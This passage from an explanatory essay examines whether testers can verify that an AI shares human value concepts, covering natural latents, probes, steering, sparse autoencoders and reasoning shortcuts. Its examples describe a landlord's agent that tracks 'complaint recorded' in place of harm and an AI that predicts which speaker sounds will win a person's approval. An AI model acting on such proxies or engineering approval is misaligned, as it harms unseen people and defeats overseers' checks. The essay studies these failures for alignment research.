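Wentworth and Lorell work through a harder version in which the coin can have any bias from 0 to 1 and is tossed in two batches of 1,000. The redundant concept is whether the first batch had more heads or more tails. Someone who sees only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about this on average, mostly because the coin might be close to fair. The theorem then guarantees that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits. A direct calculation gives about 0.04, well below that limit.

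### Is harm a natural latent?

Many pairs of observations have no natural latent. Suppose two faulty smoke alarms give the same reading 90% of the time. Anything you could work out with certainty from each alarm on its own would have to be constant, so it couldn't explain why they usually agree.

Whether harm looks natural depends on which parts of the world the tester chooses. Suppose again that 100 repairs in 1,000 harm someone, 95 of the harmed tenants complain and nobody else does. Let X₁ be whether the tenant was harmed and X₂ be the complaints file. X₁ reveals harm exactly, and X₂ reduces the uncertainty about harm from 0.47 bits to 0.045, so harm looks close to natural.

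But the remaining 0.045 bits of uncertainty come from the five tenants who don't complain. An agent whose only relevant concept is "complaint recorded" is using X₂ as its latent variable, as Bob is allowed to. The theorem correctly guarantees that a tester could work out harm from the agent's concept with at most 0.09 bits of uncertainty. The average error is small, but it includes every case the tester is worried about.

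The tester could choose other parts of the world, such as the tenant's health and the temperature of the flat. Then the theorem wouldn't apply to an agent that thinks only about complaints, because complaints don't fully explain why cold flats and illness go together. To explain that, an agent would have to represent something closer to harm, so the theorem is more useful if harm has observable effects that don't depend on anyone complaining.

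Alice and Bob must also divide the world into the same two parts and make the same predictions about both. This is a strong assumption for an AI that predicts better than people do. The theorem also doesn't establish how complicated the translation is or provide a way to find it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agents would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

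### The dispute over natural abstractions

The natural abstraction hypothesis is that different minds in the same environment tend to arrive at the same concepts. Wentworth and Lorell support this by arguing that a system with limited capacity will often use a natural latent to predict one part of the world from another, because a natural latent contains the least information that can explain how the two parts are related. They also cite the convergence between neural networks that Huh and colleagues reported, although later studies found that some of this convergence depends on how researchers measure it.

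In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth (2024) traces most of his disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky to this hypothesis. Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superhuman AI is likely to kill everyone, had written that an AI's thoughts are "utterly alien on a staggering scale".

Yudkowsky's reply to the post is more moderate about some concepts. He wouldn't be surprised to find thoughts about electrons in an AI, but he expects less overlap in concepts about actions. He expects much less in reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. For example, an AI that has no sense of effort may have no concept of "easy to understand" and might instead sort problems by which of its methods work on them. Yudkowsky considers both human values and corrigibility (roughly, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down) heavily reflective.

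The discussion below the post gives examples. Much of what people value concerns their own feelings and their control over their own future, so it depends on facts about human minds. By contrast, a robot's goal of reducing the amount of blue in the world barely depends on the robot.

One reply is that an AI has to predict people, and treating them as pursuing goals is an efficient way to do so. Human values should therefore appear somewhere in its model. Wentworth makes a similar argument about the concept "easy for a human to understand". An AI might need this concept to predict people, even though it wouldn't use it in its own thinking as people do. If so, the AI has concepts for a translator to find, but finding them wouldn't show that the AI's own choices depend on them.

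Another commenter asked whether two people would have the same problem, since no two brains are alike and people may have different ideas of being helpful. Someone answered that human brains share nearly the same design, so people should differ from each other much less than from an AI. The commenter then asked how much difference is too much, and nobody in the exchange had a way to measure it. The question has some basis, because Marti and colleagues' survey found large differences between people's concepts even of common animals. But people can usually question and stop each other, and the commenter's original question was about cases where one side has much more power.

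In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith points out that AI developers have an advantage over natural selection. Evolution couldn't make people want to maximize their genetic fitness directly, because until recently people had no concept of it. AIs will plausibly have concepts such as honesty and helpfulness much earlier in their development. Carlsmith thinks this makes those concepts more likely to shape what AIs want, though an AI can understand honesty without caring about it.

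Wentworth gives an extreme example of how an AI could deal with people successfully without using their concepts. An AI that models everything as quantum fields could predict which sounds from its speaker will lead someone to approve a plan, without dividing the world into people, companies and plans. Another participant in the discussion explains that this goes wrong when nobody is supervising the AI. A supervised AI only has to predict what its supervisor will actually do. If there is no supervisor, the AI's answer to "Would a person accept this?" depends on whatever substitute for a person it has learned. That substitute may have matched the real supervisor in every training case and still be quite different elsewhere.

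Wentworth thinks there is about a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about this. He writes that a 99% chance of doom would seem reasonable to him in that case. These are personal judgements, and so far the theorem supports them only for concepts that someone has shown to be natural.

### A translation that fits anything

Even if a tester finds a map that seems to translate an AI's concepts perfectly, the match may come from the map rather than the AI. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily this can happen with causal abstraction, a method for checking whether a neural network carries out a particular algorithm. Researchers change the network's activations and see whether its output changes as it would if the network were running that algorithm.

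In one of their tasks, the network sees two pairs of items and must answer yes if both pairs match or neither does, and no otherwise. One possible algorithm first works out whether the left pair matches. To test whether the network uses it, researchers run the network on one input where the left pair matches and another where it doesn't, then copy the part of the activations that supposedly stores "left pair matches" from one run to the other. If the network uses the algorithm, the answer should flip. The score is the percentage of such swaps that produce the answer the algorithm predicts.

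The information may be spread across many numbers, so researchers first use a map to rearrange the activations, then make the swap and reverse the map. Most studies allow only linear maps, such as rotations. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear, and some networks seem to store information non-linearly.

Sutter and colleagues prove that without such a limit, a perfect map exists between any network and any algorithm that meet a few conditions. The possible inputs must be countable, as pieces of text are. Every layer of the network must preserve all the information about the input and be able to lead to every output. The network must also solve the task and have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

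These conditions allow a kind of cheating. If a layer still contains the whole input, a powerful enough map can compute the algorithm's answer itself, then set the activations to make the network output it.

The experiments show that computers can learn such maps in practice. On the matching task, a non-linear map scored over 80% on a network with random weights, which had learned nothing. The researchers also tested language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on a task where a sentence introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and then says that Kristi gave something to someone. The model should predict "Juana". Only the larger models learned to do this. Yet non-linear maps scored 100% on models with random weights, as if those models were carrying out an algorithm for a task they couldn't do.

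The researchers calculated these scores on examples they hadn't used to train the maps, so testing on new examples wouldn't have exposed the problem. But the maps don't always succeed. For one algorithm on the matching task, every kind of map scored about 50%, probably because even the non-linear ones weren't powerful enough. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data.

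Suppose the landlord's tester trains a powerful map that predicts "harm" from the agent's activations with perfect accuracy. If the activations contain the tenant's age, the date and the work order, the map could have learned to infer from these who would be harmed. The agent would then have the information but not the concept, like the scratching robot in Tien and colleagues' experiments. The tester would have a good detector of harm but would have learned little about how the agent thinks.

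A translation is therefore evidence about the AI only if the tester limits what the map can do. Simple maps can distinguish between networks. In the largest language model that Sutter and colleagues tested, linear maps scored almost perfectly only after full training, while a powerful non-linear map did so at every stage, even before training. As with similarity scores, the tester can use an untrained copy of the network as a baseline. Researchers have a similar disagreement about how complicated probes, small programs trained to read information from activations, should be.

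Strict limits also have a drawback. Christiano and colleagues considered penalizing complicated reporters, hoping that a direct translator would be simpler than a simulation of a whole person. Their counterexample is a predictor with a large, detailed model of the world. An honest translation becomes more complicated as the number of steps between the predictor's concepts and human ones grows, while a human simulator stays the same size, so past some point the penalty favours the simulator. Whether real systems reach that point depends on how far their concepts are from human ones, which the tester is trying to find out.

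## What do measurements inside language models show about their value concepts?

One of the simplest maps from an AI's activations to a human concept is a direction, a list of weights, one for each number in the activations. The weighted sum of those numbers is a score that should be high when the concept is present. A map this simple can do little computation that the AI hasn't already done. Researchers have found directions in language models for moral concepts and for dozens of values, but finding out whether a model acts on them takes further experiments.

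### Reading a concept as a direction

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for five moral concerns in 14 language models. The concerns are care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, and they come from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory of what people's moral judgements draw on. To find the direction for care, the researchers gave a model short scenarios about care and a second set about other things, and recorded its activations at the end of each one. They then calculated

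v = average activations for care − average activations for the second set

and scaled v to a length of 1. The score for a new text with activations z is v · z.

For a value such as honesty, researchers often use the model's responses instead. They average the activations over responses that express honesty, then subtract the average over responses that oppose it.

The direction a tester finds depends on which examples they contrast. Suppose the activations of the landlord's agent include one number that is 1 when a tenant comes to harm and another that is 1 when a complaint is on record. The tester contrasts harmful repairs that led to complaints, (1, 1), with harmless repairs that didn't, (0, 0). The difference is (1, 1), or about (0.71, 0.71) when scaled to length 1. The tenant who falls ill and tells nobody, (1, 0), and the one who complains about the paint, (0, 1), both score 0.71 along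 this direction. The tester might call it the harm direction, but it responds just as much to complaints. If the tester instead contrasted harmful and harmless repairs that nobody complained about, the difference would be (1, 0), which responds only to harm.

### Information that a model has but doesn't use

A linear probe is a direction in a model's activations that researchers find by training, usually on labelled examples. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes two standard checks on probes. One is a control task, which gives each word a random label. If a probe learns the random labels as easily as the real ones, it may just be memorizing words. In the other check, researchers delete the direction from the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

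The second check is necessary because a model can hold information that it never uses. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) shows this in small networks trained on sequences of nested brackets. Probes could read nesting depth, a measure of distance, and which open bracket had to close next from the activations. Deleting the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, but performance collapsed when the researchers stopped a network from attending to the bracket that had to close next.

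The same problem affects probes meant for safety. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a probe for true and false statements into smaller components, then deleted some of them from a language model's activations. Deleting components chosen partly by how active they were changed the model's behaviour only 17.6% of the time. Deleting the components most closely aligned with the probe changed it about a third as often.

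In *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), a probe of a 14-billion-parameter model perfectly identified who was supposed to act in sentences like "Anna promised Ben to leave", but the model itself got only 79.2% of them right. A tester who used such a probe to grade a model's understanding of harm could give it a much higher grade than its decisions deserve.

A model may also use information that a probe fails to find. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image networks that count objects. In the middle layers, some activations influenced the count even though a probe could barely read it from them. In the final layer, a probe could read the count from activations that no longer influenced it.

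Researchers can also test a direction by steering, which means adding a multiple of it to the activations while the model works:

new z = z + αv

where α sets the strength. Yu and colleagues found that steering along their moral directions shifted the models' moral judgements in predictable ways. This is better evidence than a probe's accuracy because it shows that something along the direction affects behaviour.

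However, that something may not be the concept in the label. If the landlord's tester steers the agent along (0.71, 0.71), the numbers for harm and complaints both rise, and the agent refuses more repairs. The tester could easily conclude that the agent cares about harm. But steering along (1, 0) would raise only the number for harm, and the agent's choices wouldn't change. Steering therefore needs contrasts that separate the two concepts, just as a preference test does.

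### Do moral directions have a human structure?

Yu and colleagues checked their directions against human judgement using Reddit posts that people had labelled with moral concerns. They measured how well each direction separated the posts with a given label from the rest, and concluded that the models distinguish the concerns in much the way people do. They also found that this structure appears before developers train a model to be helpful, and that that training changes it selectively.

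Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, reached a more mixed result with three smaller models. He trained a separate probe for each of six concerns, the five above plus liberty. The average cosine between the resulting directions was 0.26 (about 75 degrees), compared with 0.013 (about 89 degrees) for a matched set of non-moral concepts. So the moral directions were distinct but had something in common, which may be morality or just emotional force.

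Moral Foundations Theory predicts that care, fairness and liberty, which protect individuals, will cluster separately from loyalty, authority and sanctity, which hold groups together. Reblitz-Richardson found no evidence of these clusters. The most consistent pairing was care with sanctity, which the theory places in different clusters.

But he could hardly have found them with this test, because six concerns can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways. Even if the predicted division had fitted best, the p-value would have been 0.10. The directions may also be noisy, because each probe had 2,049 parameters and was trained on only 64 sentences, which another language model had written.

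He also trained probes on dilemmas that set two concerns against each other, such as a nurse who breaks the rules to relieve a dying patient's pain. Dilemmas that shared a concern had more similar directions than those that didn't (average cosine 0.273 versus 0.196), but the two concerns in a dilemma left most of its direction unexplained. A tester who had directions for care and authority would know fairly little about how the model represents a conflict between them.

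### When training on one value changes another

Both studies tested whether models' directions match categories that psychologists had already defined. Another approach is to train a model on one value and see which others change with it. If two values have unrelated names but keep changing together, the model may represent them as parts of the same thing.

Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*. They took 66 values from the constitution Anthropic wrote to describe how its models should behave, such as not telling white lies, even to make people feel good. They had enough data to compare two training methods on 49 of these values. One method trained the model to prefer the response that better expressed the value, using 4,000 pairs of responses per value. The other trained the model to imitate responses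 that expressed the value, using 5,000 generated prompts per value. They applied both methods to four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, training a separate copy for each value.

They then tested every copy on all 66 values, using 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. A language model scored how well each action fitted each value. If a is the average score for some value before training and a′ is the score afterwards, the effect of training is

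G = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the score rises

G = (a′ − a) / a if it falls

Suppose a model acts considerately in 60% of the relevant scenarios. If training it on honesty raises the rate to 80%, G is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, because training has closed half of the gap to 100%. If the rate falls to 45% instead, G is −0.15/0.6 = −0.25.

The researchers wanted to predict these effects before training. They represented each value in several ways, measured how similar each pair of values was, and checked whether training on one value had a larger effect on more similar ones. Similarity between the values' written descriptions barely predicted the effects, with a rank correlation of 0.05. The best methods based on activations reached 0.45.

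Training on honesty might affect tact more than training on tact affects honesty, but a similarity score is the same in both directions, so it can't capture this difference. The highest achievable correlation was about 0.89, and even the best methods fell far short of it. A correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about 20% of the variation in ranks.

The program for comparing texts did substantially better when the researchers gave it examples of responses for and against each value, so a weak program doesn't fully explain the poor result for descriptions. The descriptions lacked information about how the models behave when they apply a value. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories, a connection that the word "empathetic" doesn't suggest.

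The groupings were also similar across models. Liu and colleagues calculated how similar each pair of values was inside each model, and these sets of similarities had an average correlation of 0.84 between models. This gives testers some reason to hope that findings about one model will apply to others, but it doesn't measure whether the models group values the way people do.

The directions also helped predict whether a model would return to its values after a departure from them. The researchers trained 64 copies of one model, each on a different set of six values, then inserted a message into the conversation that went against those values, as if the model had already written it. Copies whose six values had more similar directions were more likely to return to those values afterwards (a correlation of 0.43). Similarity between the values' descriptions had a correlation of only 0.12, which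 could be chance.

Finally, the researchers grouped 266 values from real conversations by their directions. This gave four groups, which they named attunement, rigor, stewardship and integrity. On a scale where random groups average 0, these groups scored 2.61 for how well they matched the effects of training. A classification based on descriptions scored 0.95, and one based on theories of human values, including Schwartz's, scored 1.62.

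So human names for values are a poor guide to which values will change together in a model. If training the landlord's agent to avoid harming tenants also made it much quicker to answer complaints, but no more careful with tenants who never complain, a tester would have reason to suspect that the agent had merged the concepts of harm and complaint.

But the tester would need to have thought of testing both. Every value in Liu and colleagues' study has a human name, and people's descriptions determined which responses counted as supporting or opposing it. So the study shows how models group human values, but it can't reveal a value that people have no name for. The scores also came from a language model, which may have its own version of each concept. If it gave warm responses higher marks for both honesty and fairness, those values would appear to change together even if only the tone had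 changed.

### Do sparse autoencoders find the model's own concepts?

A sparse autoencoder starts without a list of human concepts. It is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time:

z ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

Each d is an entry in the dictionary, each f is how active that entry is, and b is a constant. Training makes the rebuilt activations as accurate as possible while keeping most of the f values at zero. Researchers, or more often a language model, then look at the texts where an entry is most active and describe what those texts have in common.

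If this method always found the same entries, they might be the model's own concepts, and a tester could search them for unfamiliar ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested whether the entries stay the same by training autoencoders on the same text in the same order and changing only the random starting point. They matched the entries of two autoencoders in two ways and counted a pair as shared if both ways produced it, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

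Only 30% of about 131,000 entries for one part of Llama 3 8B were shared, compared with 42% for the much smaller Pythia 160M. When the researchers trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35% of the entries in each appeared in none of the others. Some of these unmatched entries had good descriptions, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. An older type of autoencoder was more stable, and earlier studies had found overlaps above 90% with smaller dictionaries.

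The size of the dictionary also affects what it contains. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with three shapes and three colours. A small dictionary can have six entries, one per shape and one per colour, and represent a blue square with two of them. A larger one can have nine entries, one per combination, and represent the blue square with a single entry. Because training rewards using few entries, the larger dictionary may combine concepts that the smaller one keeps separate.

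To look for such combinations, they trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 entries of one they had built for GPT-2. It broke an entry for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people and Germany. In a check on 1,000 entries, a language model given only the descriptions of the parts picked the right entry from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts accounted for only about 55% of the variation between entries.

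Larger dictionaries also contained entries with no counterpart in smaller ones. A tester looking for silent harm might therefore find one entry for it, separate entries for harm and for missing complaints, or no relevant entry, depending on the dictionary size they chose.

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that even a completely stable dictionary doesn't guarantee a unique breakdown of a model's activations. Suppose the dictionary has entries for harm (1, 0), complaints (0, 1) and reported harm (0.71, 0.71). The activations (2, 1) could be two units of harm plus one of complaints, or one unit of harm plus 1.41 of reported harm. Both use two entries and fit equally well. Nelson and colleagues identify conditions that nearly rule out this ambiguity, and their redesigned autoencoder is more stable and more accurate than the standard one.

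More recent work makes the instability look less serious for most purposes. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and found that an entry reappeared in about 75% of the others on average. Most entries appeared in nearly every run, but a smaller group almost never reappeared. These unstable entries mostly responded to surface patterns such as punctuation and word fragments, and removing them did little damage to the model's predictions. Together they covered much the same region of the activations in each run, so the autoencoders had found something real there but divided it up differently.

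More training data helps too. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on less data with a reference autoencoder trained on 500 million tokens (words or parts of words). For one design, the share of entries that closely matched the reference's rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. But even the autoencoder with the least data rebuilt the activations nearly as well as the reference, so accurate rebuilding doesn't guarantee that another run would find the same concepts.

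The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that common, clear entries and broad groups of related entries tend to be stable, while rare or context-specific entries vary a lot. This matters for value tests because the cases that separate harm from complaints are rare. Removing an entry that responded only to silent harm would barely affect a model's average performance on ordinary text, even if it mattered greatly to the frail tenant. Nobody has shown that value concepts are often among the unstable entries, though, and Gerasimov and colleagues' examples suggest that most of these entries are trivial.

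The written descriptions can also be wrong. Researchers usually check a description by testing whether it predicts where the entry will be active in new text. If 95 of every 100 harmed tenants complain, the description "harm to tenants" would predict very well where an entry for complaints is active. According to work that Gerasimov and colleagues cite, automatic descriptions can look plausible even when the autoencoder is applied to a network with random weights.

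### New words for a model's concepts

If no human word fits a model's concept, any description in existing words may be slightly wrong. Hewitt and colleagues suggest inventing new words. They accept that a long enough description might capture any concept, but point out that people would struggle to discuss buildings if they had to define "house" every time. Using a new word also helps researchers remember that the concept may differ from the human one it resembles.

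The method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only the list of numbers that represents it. The rest of the model stays the same, so the model behaves exactly as before unless someone uses the word. The training data are pairs of responses to prompts that contain the word, and the word comes to mean whatever makes the model favour the better response in each pair.

Two of their experiments taught Gemma a human concept. In one, they replaced "ensure" with a new word in requests for answers of a certain length, up to 1,000 words. The original model never produced the right length on the test questions, but with the new word it often did. In the other, Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9 with the help of a new word for diversity. Random guessing finds the number within ten tries 69% of the time. Without the new word, Gemma nearly always said 5 or 7, so it found the number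 only about 20% of the time even after 100 tries. With the word, its guesses were much more varied.

A third experiment went in the other direction, from the model to people. Gemma wrote several answers to each question and scored them, and the researchers trained a word to mean whatever separated its highest-scoring answers from its lowest. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely good in this sense, Gemma wrote an effusive one. When they asked for one that was extremely "not good", it refused, saying it couldn't provide unsafe recipes. Refusals were often among the answers Gemma had scored lowest, so the experiment revealed a part of Gemma's standards that people might not have expected.

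The effect was small. On average, Gemma scored answers to the "extremely good" request 3.8 out of 5 and answers to the "extremely not good" request 3.2. People can also use the word to refer to the model's concept, but they still have to work out what it means from examples.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tested whether people can learn a machine's concepts from examples alone. They used AlphaZero, a program that became better at chess than any human by playing against itself. Before it moves, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations. The researchers compared the activations along the line it chose, z⁺, with those along worse lines, z⁻, and looked for a direction v such that

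v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step. Among the directions that met this condition, they chose the one with the smallest total weight, to leave out anything irrelevant. They also looked for directions with the inequality reversed, because some plans work by avoiding something.

This produced many candidate concepts, which the researchers filtered in two ways. First, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a concept and checked whether it then chose the full version's moves in new positions. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts. Second, they removed 27.1% of the rest because patterns from human games could describe those concepts about as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games.

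Four of the world's top grandmasters took part in the study. Each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. A move counted as correct only if AlphaZero would have played it.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
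| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Each grandmaster had 12 or 16 puzzles per stage. Together they solved 13 of 52 before and 24 of 52 after. The fourth grandmaster improved by one puzzle.

One concept combined improving one's own pieces with restricting the opponent's. In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop just to provoke a pawn move, then retreats the bishop to the square where the grandmaster would have put it in the first place. The pawn move leaves a weakness that later makes it worth giving up the queen. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the first four puzzles and two of the second four.

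Another concept involved giving up material for space. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson, but in a later puzzle rejected the move AlphaZero chose because the opponent could then try to keep the extra material.

The improvement is hard to interpret because the grandmasters had no comparison group. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, or the grandmasters may have picked up AlphaZero's general style rather than particular concepts. The researchers ran a comparison only for the weaker program, which learned much more from positions that illustrated a concept than from random AlphaZero positions.

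It's also unclear whether the concepts were new, since space, active pieces and a safe king are all familiar ideas in chess. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero differs from people mainly in which of these ideas it treats as important in a given position, because it never learned rules of thumb such as getting the king to safety early. In the notation of reward functions, at least part of the difference may therefore be in the weights w rather than the features φ.

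A value tester could borrow the design by studying some of an AI's decisions and then trying to predict new ones. Suppose the tester saw the landlord's agent refuse to paint a flat after a tenant complained about the colour, then replace the boiler of a frail tenant who was cold but hadn't complained. The tester might soon learn to predict the agent's decisions without having a word for its concept. But the tester would still have to decide whether the AI's unfamiliar values were acceptable, whereas in chess the result of the game shows whether a strange idea was good.

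## Does passing every test in human terms amount to agreement?

The lessons grandmasters drew from AlphaZero's solutions were useful only if its later moves followed the same pattern. Value tests have the same weakness, because a tester sees a finite number of choices and must infer the others. Better testing can reduce uncertainty about the unseen choices, but it can't settle whether an AI that made the same choice as the tester in every possible case would also share the tester's values. That depends on what values are, which philosophers debated long before anyone tested an AI.

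### Green and grue

Nelson Goodman set out the problem of untested cases in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Every emerald that anyone has examined has been green, so people expect the next one to be green. Goodman invented the word "grue" to show that the evidence alone doesn't justify this expectation. If the cutoff is, say, the start of 2040, a thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before then, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far has therefore been grue as well as green. But if all emeralds are grue, those first examined in 2040 or later will be blue.

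Whether a word looks contrived depends on the vocabulary you start with. Goodman used a second word, "bleen", to answer the objection that "grue" is contrived because its definition includes a date. A thing is bleen if it is blue and someone examines it before 2040, or if it is green and nobody does. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would find "green" contrived, because they would define it as "grue if examined before 2040 and bleen otherwise".

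Goodman's answer was that people are entitled to keep using "green" because they have made many predictions with it and none with "grue". Quine added in "Natural Kinds" (1969) that people are born with similar senses of which things are alike, shaped by natural selection. Both answers work fairly well between people, but an AI has no evolved sense of likeness, and its record of predictions comes from its training. The landlord's agent's concept "complaint recorded" is like "grue" because it matched harm in every case the tester wrote.

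### Right answers from the wrong concepts

Machine learning researchers have found the same problem in neuro-symbolic systems, where a neural network picks out concepts in an input and logical rules turn those concepts into an answer. Developers usually train these systems on correct answers alone, without labels for the concepts. A reasoning shortcut is a set of unintended concepts that still yields all the right answers.

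*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that must stop if it sees a red light or a pedestrian. If its network labels pedestrians as red lights, the car still stops every time it should. More driving of the same kind wouldn't expose the error, because both labels lead to the same action. But if the network were reused in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance would drive at pedestrians during emergencies.

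Formal proof doesn't help here either. The survey *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) notes that engineers sometimes try to prove that a car always stops for pedestrians. If the proof relies on the network's own "pedestrian" label, it could be valid and still not apply to actual pedestrians.

The number of shortcuts can be calculated. Let g be a combination of true concepts, α the map from true concepts to the ones the network reports, and β the rule that turns concepts into an answer. A map gets everything right if

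β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the data

and every such map except the intended one is a shortcut. The survey's simplified driving task has three yes-or-no concepts (green light, red light, pedestrian), which make eight combinations. One of these means "go" and seven mean "stop". A network that can relabel whole scenes could turn each of the seven into any of the seven, so 7⁷ = 823,543 maps give perfect driving.

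*Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-Based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) uses a task in which a system sees pictures of two handwritten digits and says whether their sum is odd or even. If the same network reads both pictures, one map relabels both digits. The answer stays right if the map turns every digit into one of the same parity, for example 2 into 8 and 3 into 1. Each of the ten digits then has five options, which gives 5¹⁰ maps. The answer also stays right if every digit changes parity, because the two changes cancel out, and this gives another 5¹⁰ maps. If only some digits change parity, some answers are wrong. For example, if 2 stays even but 4 becomes odd, the sum of 2 and 4 comes out odd.

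So 2 × 5¹⁰ = 19,531,250 maps give the right answer every time, and only one of them reads the digits correctly. A tester could try all 100 pairs of digits, see 100 right answers and still not know which map the network uses. A wrong map would show up only if someone used the digits for another purpose, such as adding up a bill.

The systems in these examples have a fixed rule. If a system also has to learn the rule, as an AI learning both concepts and values does, errors in the concepts and errors in the rule can cancel out. In a version with fewer digits, Bortolotti and colleagues counted more than a thousand times as many shortcuts when the rule was learned as when it was fixed.

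They also trained such a system on three sorts of pair: two even digits, two odd digits, and an odd digit followed by an even one. It could succeed by turning even digits into 0 and odd digits into 1, then subtracting the second from the first. That gives the right answer for all three sorts, but for an even digit followed by an odd one it gives −1, which isn't a valid answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, the trained systems averaged 0.99 on the familiar sorts of pair and 0.01 on the missing one. As with an emerald that turns out to be blue in 2040, the failure appeared only in a case outside the earlier evidence.

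### When do right answers fix the concepts?

Identifiability means that the available data allow only one answer, up to harmless relabelling. Bortolotti and colleagues prove that a system's concepts and rule are identifiable under four conditions:

- The input settles which true concepts are present, so a picture of a 3 can't also be a picture of a 5.
- The true concepts settle the answer.
- The system can't become more confident in an answer by hedging between two readings that lead to different answers.
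- The number of shortcuts, counted as above but including wrong rules, is zero.

Any system that fits the data as well as possible must then have the intended concepts and rule, though possibly under different names. The result assumes unlimited data, and in practice most of the difficulty is in the last condition.

Adding two digits meets that condition if the same network reads each digit separately. For tasks like this with a known rule, the survey describes a simple check that uses pairs of identical digits. Under addition, the ten pairs from 0 and 0 to 9 and 9 all have different answers, so each digit has only one possible reading. Under the parity rule, all ten pairs come out even.

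A few good examples can rule out more misreadings than thousands of poor ones. Suppose the system has seen only that 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and still get both sums right. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 forces it to read 5 correctly, and the first sum then fixes 4. Adding 5 + 3 = 8 fixes 3, and the second sum then fixes 2. For a value test, this suggests asking questions that have many possible answers. If a tester only marks actions as acceptable or unacceptable, a huge number of situations share each answer, and an AI can confuse those situations with one another and still pass.

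Checking for the most obvious confusions isn't enough. According to *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026), a task can rule out every swap of two concepts and still allow longer cycles, in which three or more concepts trade places. In rock, paper, scissors, a system that learns only from who won will get some results wrong if it swaps rock and paper. But if it reads rock as paper, paper as scissors and scissors as rock, it will get every result right.

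These theorems also assume that the system has the right number of places for concepts, each with the right number of possible values. According to the survey, no one has explored the case where the two sides draw their concepts from different sets, which may well be the situation of someone testing an unfamiliar AI. It is also unclear whether large language models have reasoning shortcuts in this strict sense, because the theory doesn't describe how they work.

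### What the remedies achieved

The number of shortcuts depends on the rule, the data, what training rewards and which maps the network can learn. Researchers have tried to change all four.

Restricting the network can prevent shortcuts. In the 2023 paper, Marconato and colleagues trained three kinds of neuro-symbolic system to add two digits, using every possible pair. Between 83% and 100% of the systems that became nearly perfect at adding had learned a shortcut. When the researchers made the network read each digit separately, none of them learned a shortcut.

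That stopped working when the researchers trained the systems on only 16 of the 100 pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. The systems scored between 85 and 99 out of 100 on the sums, but less than 1 on the digits. The researchers then tried three more remedies: a penalty if the system couldn't redraw the picture from its concepts, a reward for using all the concepts about equally often, and labels for some of the concepts.

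| Remedy | Digit score, DeepProbLog | Digit score, Semantic Loss | Digit score, Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Redrawing | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Even use | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Concept labels | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Even use and labels | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

No single remedy was reliable, and even the combinations worked badly for one of the systems.

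In another experiment, three systems scored about 0 on identifying the digits in pictures when they learned only to add them, and between 38 and 78 when they learned only to multiply them. When they learned to do both, all three scored above 98. If two digits have a sum of 9 and a product of 20, they must be 4 and 5, but the sum and product don't determine which picture shows which digit.

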